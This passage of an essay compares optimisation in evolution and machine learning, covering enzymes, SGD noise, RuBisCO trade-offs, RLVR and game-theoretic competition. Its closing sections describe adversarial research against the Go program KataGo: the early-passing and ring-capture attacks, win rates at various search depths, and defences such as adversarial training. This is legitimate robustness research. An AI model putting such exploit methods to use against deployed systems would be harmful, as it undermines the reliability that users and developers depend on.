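The drift explanation relies on diminishing returns. Most enzymes work in a chain, and once one of them is fast, the others limit the flow. Suppose the flow is proportional to x/(1 + x), where x is the speed of one enzyme relative to the rest of the chain. Doubling x from 1 to 2 raises the flow by a third. Doubling it from 1,000 raises the flow by 0.05%, and doubling it from 100,000 raises the flow by 0.0005%. If fitness is proportional to flow, drift would outweigh selection for the 0.0005% gain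 in a population of 10,000.

Bar-Even and colleagues found that enzymes in secondary metabolism, which makes products less central to the cell, are on average about 30 times slower than those in central metabolism. This fits the drift explanation, since selection on them should be weaker. Bacterial enzymes are also better than those of organisms with more complex cells, which usually have smaller effective populations, but the difference is surprisingly small. *E. coli* has an effective population size of about 400 million, so even a gain of 0.0005% should spread easily. A faster enzyme would also let the cell save energy by making fewer copies of it. Lynch's chapter suggests that the data may be too uneven to show the full difference, and calls the low efficiency of enzymes one of the "big unsolved mysteries of evolutionary biochemistry".

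Labourel and Rajon, in *Resource Uptake and the Evolution of Moderately Efficient Enzymes*, modelled how cells take up and process nutrients. They too found a plateau where making an enzyme faster hardly raises fitness. Real enzymes vary enormously in efficiency, which a plateau shared by all enzymes can't explain, because even a slight excess of harmful mutations would then keep them within a narrow range. The paper concludes that the plateau starts at a different place for each enzyme, depending on factors such as how fast nutrients enter the cell and whether the reaction can run backwards. Drift can then explain why an enzyme stops improving near the edge of its plateau, but the chemistry and the rest of the cell determine where the edge is.

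### The noise floor of SGD

SGD faces a similar limit because it estimates the gradient from a small batch of data. Take one parameter θ whose best value is zero, and let its loss be ½hθ², where h is the curvature. The true gradient is hθ, but the batch gives hθ + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². With a learning rate of η, one step changes the parameter to

θ′ = (1 − ηh)θ − ηε.

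Let V be the average of θ². After the step, this average is (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ². The first part has shrunk because the step moves the parameter towards its best value, while the second part is new noise. The two effects balance when

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)),

which is about ησ²/(2h) for small steps. The average excess loss is ½hV, so it settles at about

ησ²/4.

Further steps at the same learning rate do not lower this floor. It is tiny for one parameter but adds up across many. If η is 0.001 and σ² is 0.0001, the floor is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for one parameter and 0.025 in total for a million independent ones.

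The curvature cancels out, just as the strength of selection did in the loss of 1/(4N) from drift. The comparison goes further, because the long-run probability of finding the parameter at a given value is proportional to

e^(−2L/(ησ²)),

where L is the loss there. Lynch's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of fitness in place of −L and N in place of 1/(ησ²). Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore has the same effect on the floor as a tenfold larger population has on drift.

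Engineers can lower the learning rate or enlarge the batch whenever they like. Averaging over four times as many examples divides σ² by four but takes four times the computation per step. A lower learning rate requires no extra computation per step, but the parameter approaches its best value more slowly. Engineers therefore often begin with large steps and shrink them towards the end. In the example, if the learning rate at step k is 1/(hk), the average excess loss after k steps is σ²/(2hk), which falls towards zero. However, the steps may become too small before parameters with low curvature have moved far enough.

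Evolution has no such controls. A population may happen to grow, and smaller improvements can then spread, but nothing enlarges it because progress has stalled. A plant breeder can test a variety on a hundred plots before choosing it, whereas natural selection favours whichever plants left more seeds, including the lucky ones. (Investors have a similar problem when they judge a fund manager by a few good years.)

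The formula assumes that the noise stays constant, which is not always true. If a network can fit every training example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero at the solution, so both the noise and the floor disappear there. Language models never reach this point because they cannot predict every next word.

### Features that training barely shapes

Some features of a network have no effect on the loss. Suppose a unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the parameters that feed into the unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's answers unchanged. Training on the loss alone favors neither version, so the result depends on the random starting point and the path of training. The last digits of most parameters also matter very little, which is why engineers can often store a trained network's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 with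 hardly any increase in loss.

Behaviour in rare situations has little effect on the average loss. If one token in a billion belongs to a certain kind of question, a better answer that lowers the loss on those tokens by 1 lowers the average loss by only 10⁻⁹. By the formula above, if two versions of a feature differ in loss by much less than ησ²/2, noisy training ends up with either version about equally often. In practice, the noise may be too weak in that direction to move the feature much, and then the feature stays roughly where the rest of training put it. The model may still answer the rare question well, but mostly because of what it learned from common ones.

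Small inconsistencies also add little to a model's loss. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a model gives it 51% when the question has one wording and 49% when it has another. The model's expected loss is only about 0.0002 higher than if it always answered 50%. If one token in a million depends on such an answer, the average loss rises by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Answers of 60% and 40% would add about a hundred times as much, because the added loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Training therefore puts the most pressure on inconsistencies that are large and common, and small or rare ones can remain after a very long run.

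Engineers can strengthen the selection pressure for a better answer to a rare question by making that question more common in the training data, if they know which question to add. If they make it a thousand times as common, a better answer lowers the average loss by a thousand times as much.

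## Constraints and trade-offs

A design can be the best available and still look poor to an engineer. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second. A signal in a copper cable travels roughly two million times as fast, but animals cannot grow insulated metal wire. A nerve fibre may therefore be near-optimal among the cables that cells can build, even though it is very slow compared with cables in general.

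Local optima, slow search and drift can all keep a process from reaching a better design that it could in principle produce. A constraint instead rules out the better design altogether. Anyone who claims that a trait is the best possible under constraints therefore has to identify the constraints and give evidence for them.

### Kinds of constraint

Some limits come from physics and apply to engineers as well as to evolution. No eye can detect half a photon, and no enzyme can process molecules faster than it meets them. Other limits, such as the lack of metal wire, come from having only certain materials to build with, and they apply only to designers restricted to those materials.

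Inheritance can prevent a population from keeping the best design. In the earlier sickle-cell example, people with one copy of the variant are the fittest, a pattern called heterozygote advantage, but their children often inherit no copies or two. If everyone had one copy, the next generation's mean fitness would be only 0.775, below the 0.91 that the population reaches under selection. A chromosome that carried both versions of the gene side by side would remove the problem, since everyone could then inherit the pair. Some *Culex* mosquitoes have such a chromosome, with an insecticide-resistant copy of a gene next to an ordinary one.

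History can also prevent a better design from evolving. The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the voice box. On the left side it runs down into the chest, loops under the aorta and returns up the neck, which in a giraffe is a detour of several metres. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route to the gills and passes behind an artery there. As necks grew longer, the artery ended up in the chest and the nerve stretched with it. Each small extension did little harm, whereas a direct route would require the embryo to arrange its nerves and arteries differently. The right-hand nerve takes the direct route in up to about one person in a hundred, nearly always because the artery it normally loops around has developed abnormally. The genetic code is similarly hard to change because thousands of proteins now depend on it.

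Finally, selection can act only on the variants that mutation and development produce. Adult centipedes have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, and the number is almost always odd. Twenty-two pairs would presumably work about as well as 21 or 23, so the pattern probably arises because the embryo forms leg-bearing segments two at a time.

A population can have plenty of variation and still lack the kind it needs. Over one generation, the average values of several traits change by

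Δz̄ = Gβ,

where β lists how strongly selection favours an increase in each trait, and the matrix G records how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. Suppose selection favours two traits equally, but every variant that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If both the variances and the strengths of selection are 1, each trait changes by 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Either trait would increase if selection favoured it alone. This constraint lasts only until a mutation appears that raises both.

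### Pareto fronts

Suppose that a cell could make four versions of an enzyme, which differ in speed and in how rarely they process the wrong molecule:

| Enzyme | Reactions per second | Correct reactions per wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 80 |
| C | 6 | 50 |
| D | 3 | 70 |

B is better than D on both goals, so there is no reason to choose D. A, B and C are Pareto-efficient and form the Pareto front, because switching from any of them to another version can improve one goal only by worsening the other. Which of them has the highest fitness depends on how much each goal matters. For example, C is best if wrong reactions do no harm, and B is best if fitness is proportional to the product of the two scores. If a chemist invents an enzyme that scores 10 and 120, none of the original four is efficient any more.

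Pareto-efficiency is a demanding standard when there are few goals, but it becomes very weak as more are added. Among 1,000 designs with random, independent scores, about seven are Pareto-efficient on two goals and about 765 on ten. Adding enough goals can therefore make almost any design Pareto-efficient.

Pareto fronts are also hard to recognise from data. In 2012, Uri Alon's research group pointed out that if performance at each task falls with distance from an ideal shape, the best compromises between two tasks lie on a line and those between three tasks fill a triangle. Biologists then reported such patterns in many traits, including the beaks of Darwin's finches. In 2021, Mengyi Sun and Jianzhi Zhang ran the standard software on data that involved no optimization, and it reported fronts very often. One reason is that related species resemble each other, which can produce a line or triangle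 without any trade-off.

### RuBisCO, the enzyme that fixes carbon

The enzyme RuBisCO attaches carbon dioxide (CO₂) to a sugar, and nearly all the carbon in living things has passed through it. It has existed for about 3.5 billion years, and its speed can limit how fast plants grow. Yet it typically completes only a few reactions per second, while the median for comparable enzymes is about 79. It also sometimes attaches oxygen instead of CO₂, which can make up a quarter of its reactions in land plants and lower their productivity by up to half.

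Tcherkez, Andrews and Farquhar argued in *Despite slow catalysis and confused substrate specificity* (2006) that RuBisCO may nevertheless be nearly perfect. CO₂ is so featureless that the enzyme can hardly bind it. The enzyme can distinguish CO₂ from oxygen only partway through the reaction, by binding tightly to a shape that only CO₂ can form. The next molecule in the reaction has a similar shape, so the enzyme binds tightly to that too and takes longer to finish. On this account, better specificity (the preference for CO₂ over oxygen) slows the enzyme.

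The original evidence came from about 20 organisms, in which faster enzymes were less specific. *Revisiting Trade-offs between Rubisco Kinetic Parameters* (2019) compared about 300 and found that most correlations, including this one, were much weaker. RuBisCO's efficiency with CO₂ was still strongly correlated with its efficiency with oxygen, so the paper still concludes that chemistry tightly constrains the enzyme. A related trade-off, between speed and affinity (how well the enzyme works when CO₂ is scarce), also looks weaker in a wider sample. In *Large variation in the Rubisco kinetics of diatoms*, it accounted for 36% of the variation among plants and other algae, but only 1.3% once the sample included diatoms, a group of single-celled algae.

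Correlations between species can also be misleading because relatives inherit similar enzymes. If one ancestor happened to have a slow, specific RuBisCO and another a fast, unspecific one, their descendants would show a trade-off even if chemistry did not require it. Bouvier, Emms and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry in flowering plants in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (2021). The strongest remaining trade-off, between speed and affinity, explained about 21–37% of the variation. Most of the others explained less than 9% or were not significant. Bouvier and colleagues conclude that ancestry has limited RuBisCO more than all the trade-offs combined, probably because the enzyme evolves slowly.

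Their data are also good evidence that some trade-off exists. Plants with C₄ photosynthesis, such as maize, concentrate CO₂ around RuBisCO, so they depend less on the enzyme's specificity. If greater specificity makes the enzyme slower, RuBisCO in these plants should have become faster and less specific. It averages 4.2 reactions per second, compared with 3.2 in ordinary plants, and its specificity is about 12% lower. The differences remain after the correction for ancestry.

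*Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest search for a fast natural RuBisCO. The team selected about 500 variants to cover the enzyme's natural diversity, made them in bacteria and obtained more than 250 measurements. None clearly exceeded 30 reactions per second at 30 °C, though a reconstruction of the probable ancestor of one fast group reached 33. These rates include a correction factor of 2.1, because the method underestimates speed. The right factor could be as low as 1.7 or as high as 2.8, which would put the ceiling between about 24 and 40, still well below 79. Fast variants came mostly from organisms that concentrate CO₂ or live where oxygen is scarce, as expected from the trade-off.

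De Pins and colleagues infer from this that RuBisCO has probably reached "Pareto optimality". Their survey cannot establish that, because it measured only speed, and a slow enzyme is Pareto-optimal only if it is good at something else. The survey also covers only evolved designs, all of which descend from one ancestor.

Laboratory experiments can test designs that did not evolve. They produced little for decades, but recent ones have done better. *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* tested more than 99% of the possible single-amino-acid changes to a RuBisCO and found rare ones that improve its affinity for CO₂. *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco* used a model to choose promising changes to the tobacco enzyme, then had bacteria that depended on the enzyme compete. Changing a single amino acid raised the enzyme's speed by 29% and its efficiency in air by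 43%. *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* (Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues, 2026) screened 15,000 variants of a bacterial RuBisCO and used the results to engineer greater tolerance of oxygen.

On those two measures, the tobacco enzyme was not even at a local optimum. A single DNA mutation can usually make this change, which replaces threonine with isoleucine, so the evolutionary optimality challenge is to explain why tobacco did not evolve it. The change may have a cost that the experiment did not measure, such as a less stable enzyme. Or slow evolution may be the whole explanation, in which case the change could benefit crops. Growing plants with the new enzyme would help decide between these explanations.

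### Whether claims of optimality can be tested

If biologists may choose the constraints after seeing a trait, they can make any trait optimal. In the extreme case, they can declare that nothing else was possible. (Similarly, any behaviour fits some utility function.)

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) complained that biologists divide an organism into separate traits and invent a story about the benefits of each. When a story fails, they invent another. When a trait seems imperfect, they call it the best compromise between competing demands, so even imperfection becomes evidence of adaptation. The title refers to the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on arches creates such spaces, but mosaics fill these so well that a visitor might think the architect made them to hold the mosaics. Gould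 and Lewontin wanted biologists to give more weight to the ways that development and ancestry limit the whole organism.

John Maynard Smith had already answered a similar charge from Lewontin in 1978. He agreed that biologists cannot test whether nature optimizes in general, but said they were not trying to. An optimality model combines assumptions about which designs are possible, what selection favours and how organisms inherit the trait. If its prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, and biologists learn about the organism by finding out which. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith defended the same view in 1990.

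Parker's work on dung flies shows how this goes in practice. A male that mates for longer replaces more of the sperm left by earlier males, but each extra minute replaces less, and he could spend the time finding another female. If g(t) is the share of eggs he fertilizes by mating for t minutes, and finding and guarding each female takes T minutes, he does best to stop when

g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T).

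At that point, another minute with this female gains him no more than his average minute does. With the measured values, the formula gives about 41 minutes, while males actually mated for about 36. Biologists later added the male's size to the model. The revised model also made a new prediction, since confirmed, that large males stop sooner because they replace sperm faster. This counts against the objection Gould and Lewontin might raise, that the addition only rescued a failed story.

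A proposed constraint or trade-off seems to deserve belief if it predicts something that researchers did not use when they proposed it. The trade-off in RuBisCO meets this standard because it predicts which plants should have the faster enzyme. The link between the giraffe's nerve and an artery also meets it, because it predicts when the nerve takes the direct route. A claim that some unknown constraint must explain the nerve's route would not meet it, because it makes no such prediction.

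Maynard Smith's reply does not answer one of Gould and Lewontin's questions, which is how often selection alone explains a trait. Biologists cannot find out if they always revise the model and never give up the assumption of optimality. Orzack and Sober's test of selection-only models is meant to answer this question. For fig wasps in figs with two mothers, the model comes close to the accuracy the test requires, but the wasps' sex ratios vary more than chance allows, so the model would probably fail the other requirement, that it fit all individuals equally well. The test still needs constraints, since even a selection-only model has to specify which designs were possible. It mainly prevents researchers from adding constraints until the model fits. Orzack and Sober would then count how many traits pass, so one success or failure cannot settle the dispute.

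### Energy use in cells and brains

The same problem affects claims that organisms are near thermodynamic limits. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

In 2017, Christopher Kempes, David Wolpert and colleagues compared this limit with the energy that cells use to build proteins. Adding one amino acid takes about four molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Choosing one of 20 amino acids corresponds to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, for which the minimum is 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Cells therefore use about 25 times the minimum, which Kempes and colleagues describe as roughly one order of magnitude above the limit and several orders of magnitude better than the best supercomputers of the time. The minimum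 assumes unlimited time, while cells often add ten or more amino acids per second with few errors. Part of the extra energy goes toward this speed and accuracy, so a cell under the same demands may have less room for improvement than a factor of 25 suggests. The estimate covers only protein synthesis.

The brain is much further from Landauer's limit. It uses about 20 watts and has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse passes on one signal per second, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 70 million times the minimum for one bit.

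Jacob Cannell argued in a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong that the brain is nevertheless close to the limits for a computer of its kind. A reliable operation needs far more energy than the theoretical minimum, and a synapse handles a graded signal carrying several bits. Most importantly, Cannell calculated the minimum energy needed to move a bit one nanometre along a wire, and the brain has an enormous amount of wiring.

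Critics rejected this last step. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply by DaemonicSigil, denies that physics requires the energy per nanometre that Cannell assumed. Optical fibres and coaxial cables, for example, carry bits over long distances using much less energy. Cannell argues that such links are too bulky to replace the brain's dense short-range wiring.

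The critics seem right that the brain is not near a thermodynamic limit. Cannell's figure depends on further assumptions about reliability, wiring and size, each of which brings the best attainable score closer to the brain's. These assumptions may be reasonable for a brain made of cells, but only those that also apply to computers matter for predicting how efficient computers could become.

### Limits on trained models

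A model's architecture can make the best attainable loss high. Suppose a network should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If it can only add up weighted inputs and a constant, its best strategy is to answer 0.5 every time. The average squared error is then 0.25. The loss is convex, so gradient descent finds this global optimum easily, but the result is useless. Adding a layer with two more units makes a perfect solution possible. (Large language models have a milder version of this constraint, since they cannot use text that no longer fits in their input.)

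The amount of data imposes a different limit. Someone who sees 100 flips of a fair coin can typically estimate its bias only to within about five percentage points. Training longer on the same 100 flips does not reduce this error, but 10,000 flips would reduce it to half a point.

In reinforcement learning, the model also produces its own data by trying things, so a strategy that it never tries cannot be rewarded. A common version for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, attempt i has the weight

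Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out. The model then learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 1% and eight attempts, this happens 92% of the time.

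### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If a model learns only from its own successes, RLVR might make it more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

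pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Trained models did better than the original "base" models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate rises from 5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both while the trained model solves only one.

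Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's attempts at the 25 hardest problems it solved in one set. On 24 of them, at least one attempt used valid reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve. They concluded that the base model sets the boundary for current RLVR. Even within that boundary, the training was far from optimal. With each of six training methods, the trained model's score on one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score on 256 attempts.

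The statistical evidence for the crossover is weaker than it first appeared. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) examined nine public models, including four from Yue and colleagues' study, at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that support disappeared after correction for the number of tests. With a much higher length limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, but two with 7 billion did not. Yang also trained models from one small base model, and all four GRPO versions fell behind it at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

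Yang reports two competition problems that the base model solved at the same rate, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Training improved performance on hard problems on average, and the losses came from the 2–3% of problems where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. A model that never gives the right answer gets no reward for it, so RLVR can get stuck much as a population does at a local optimum.

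Total scores can also hide new successes behind larger losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but more problems went from solved to unsolved. Separately, *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a small model gained 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%. Some of these changes are probably luck, because a model with a success rate of one in a thousand fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. But Chen and colleagues also trained a model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, using a method that still penalizes wrong answers when every attempt fails. On difficult benchmarks, this raised the score with 256 attempts above the base model's.

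*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample to a fixed boundary. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for sorting robots by coloured patterns, so no model could have seen it before. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and ordinary RLVR made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After about 100 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct, but that was enough to begin learning from complete solutions. Success stayed below 1% for another 450 steps or so, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Partial credit rewarded small improvements, which also allow evolution to find a distant function. The method only works on tasks where a partly correct answer can be recognised. In another set of tasks, trained models still did badly when a problem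 required a different kind of strategy.

Outside help can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues repeatedly gave models about 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then continued training with GRPO. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the architecture had not been the limit, but since the solutions came from a teacher, it does not show that the models could have found them alone.

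These experiments used fairly small models, and whether their gains count as new abilities depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new solutions by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in ten million attempts, so no realistic test would find a success. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time without having learned any new steps.

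## Mismatched and moving targets of selection

A process can do very well on its own score and still produce a result that looks poor to an observer using a different score. This often happens when designs compete, because the best design then depends on what the others do.

### Competition that lowers everyone's payoff

In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy. Once nearly everyone follows such a strategy, selection keeps out any rare alternative. Let E(X, Y) be the payoff, in offspring, to an individual that plays X against one that plays Y. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

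E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The first line compares how well I and J do against I, the opponent a rare J almost always meets. If they do equally well, the few meetings with J decide the outcome. Hamilton's sex ratio for fig wasps is a strategy of this kind.

Suppose two animals meet at a territory worth 4 offspring. If both are peaceful "doves", each is equally likely to get it, so each gains 2 on average. A "hawk" is ready to fight and takes the territory from any dove. Two hawks fight until one is injured and has 8 fewer offspring as a result, so each gets (4 − 8)/2 = −2 on average.

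If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 4 − 6p and a dove's is 2 − 2p. In a population of doves, each dove gets 2 but a rare hawk gets 4, so hawks spread until the average payoffs are equal. This happens at p = ½, where both are 1. Selection has halved the population's average payoff, although it favoured the individuals with higher payoffs at every step.

Playing hawk half the time is evolutionarily stable. Pure hawks and pure doves do as well against this mixed strategy as it does against itself, so the second line of the definition applies. The mixed strategy satisfies it because it gets 3 against a dove, where another dove gets 2, and −1 against a hawk, where another hawk gets −2. No individual can do better by changing its strategy, yet everyone would be better off if all were doves.

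### The stagnation paradox

No one believes that populations grow much faster today than they did in the Triassic, yet they should if selection keeps raising fitness and fitter populations grow faster. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) explains how fitness can keep improving and yet stay the same.

A habitat that can support only two million organisms might start with a million of an ancestral type and a million of an evolved type that is 70% fitter. After a round of competition, there are about 1,259,000 evolved organisms and 741,000 ancestral ones. The ratio of evolved to ancestral organisms is now 1.7, but the total is still two million. Once the ancestral type has died out, each evolved organism just replaces itself, as each ancestor did before the evolved type appeared.

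The change in fitness has two parts. When the evolved type was rare among its ancestors, each of its members left 1.7 offspring instead of 1, a gain of 0.7. Now that its competitors are equally good, each leaves 1, a loss of 0.7. Fisher's theorem covers only the gain. Fisher called the loss a deterioration of the environment, which can be confusing because the deterioration consists of better competitors.

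The rising fitness of Lenski's bacteria is also a measure of how well they compete. Kokko points out that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows in its own flask, partly because the evolved cells are larger.

Competition can even make a population perform worse, as in the earlier example of the tall plants. Male elk with large antlers win more matings, but if all the males had smaller antlers, they would father just as many calves in total and use fewer resources to grow their antlers. Plant breeders have raised crop yields by choosing shorter plants, which put fewer resources into outgrowing their neighbours.

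It is unclear how often contests between males harm a population overall. Large horns seem to raise the risk of extinction in antelopes, sheep and their relatives. But contests between males can also remove harmful genes without reducing the number of young that females produce. Kokko discusses an analysis of evolution experiments that found both harmful and beneficial effects. The evidence for a benefit was weaker for measures more closely related to population fitness.

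Some biologists would reserve the word "adaptation" for changes that raise population fitness. Kokko objects that antlers would then belong in the same category as the decay of a small population through harmful mutations. This objection seems right, since antlers help deer win fights. But it means that a trait can be an adaptation without making the species better off.

### Selection that goes in circles

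Some games have no stable strategy, so selection never settles on one. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three kinds. Orange-throated males hold large territories and take females from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak matings in the orange males' territories. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow males away. In the 1990s, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively watched the most common kind change from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue within about six years.

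The game of rock, paper, scissors shows why this can go on forever. Let r, p and s be the shares of a population that play each move, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1. The average payoff is s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors. Each share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population's average, which is always zero. Since the three payoffs also add to zero, the product r × p × s never changes.

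If the three moves start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the product of the shares stays at 0.03. The population cannot settle at a third each, where the product would be 0.037, or at a single move, where it would be zero, so the shares keep cycling. If a loss lowers payoff more than a win raises it, the swings widen until one move after another nearly disappears.

Each newly common move beats the one it replaced. Someone who compared each common move only with the previous one would see steady progress, even though the population keeps returning to where it began.

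### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Selection also acts among the genes within an organism. Normally, each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg, so a variant spreads mainly by helping its carriers reproduce. In meiotic drive, a variant gets into more than half of the successful sperm or eggs and can spread even if it harms its carriers.

The t haplotype, a block of genes on one chromosome of the house mouse, damages sperm that carry the ordinary version of the chromosome and protects sperm that carry t. Males with one copy pass it to about 90% or more of their offspring, while females pass it to half. If carriers are otherwise as fit as other mice, their number therefore grows by a factor of about 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 per generation while t is rare. But many versions of t kill every embryo that inherits two copies.

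If males pass t to a share k of their offspring and mating is random, drive and embryo deaths balance when the share of adults that carry t is

1 − √((1 − k)/k).

With k = 0.9, two thirds of adults carry t. Sixty percent of sperm and a third of eggs then carry it, so a fifth of all embryos inherit it from both parents and die. If inheritance were fair (k = 0.5), selection would eliminate t.

Surveys of wild mice have found far fewer carriers than this, partly because carriers have fewer healthy sperm and do badly when a female mates with several males. Even so, a very long period of selection has not removed t, despite how much it harms mice, because t also gains from the way it gets into sperm.

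### How a weak player beats KataGo

A design can also score very well on average and still do terribly in situations that were rare while it developed. The best-studied example is KataGo, a program that plays Go. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learns by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search explores the suggestions. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner.

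KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary games. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a handicap of two extra stones when he won a three-game match against it in July 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network in any position, but not to its parameters. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

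The team then trained a new adversary against the protected program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture. More search helps, but not enough:

| Search per move by KataGo (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
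|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. A search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. According to *Beyond the board*, a later summary by the researchers, human amateurs can also use the strategy to beat programs like KataGo.

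We can therefore no longer safely assume that a strange move by KataGo is sound when a ring is on the board. In Arbital's terms, KataGo is not efficient relative to someone who knows the trick, although it still plays far better than that person in ordinary games.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the attack was under way. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against an improved KataGo with 4,096 visits.

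Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. All of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack, and KataGo or its replacement had 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Self-play from selected ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
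| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

For the second defence, the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the first eight adversaries but was vulnerable to the ninth. A separate adversary, which had not played any of the intermediate versions and had used less than 5% of the computation spent on KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits. It won only 4% when KataGo had 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder.

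The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether the type of network caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so it might struggle to recognise a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. But the same trick also worked against the transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types of network and reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. This suggests that the type of network matters somewhat, though a new adversary might win more often.

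Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently predicting that it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the recapture. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

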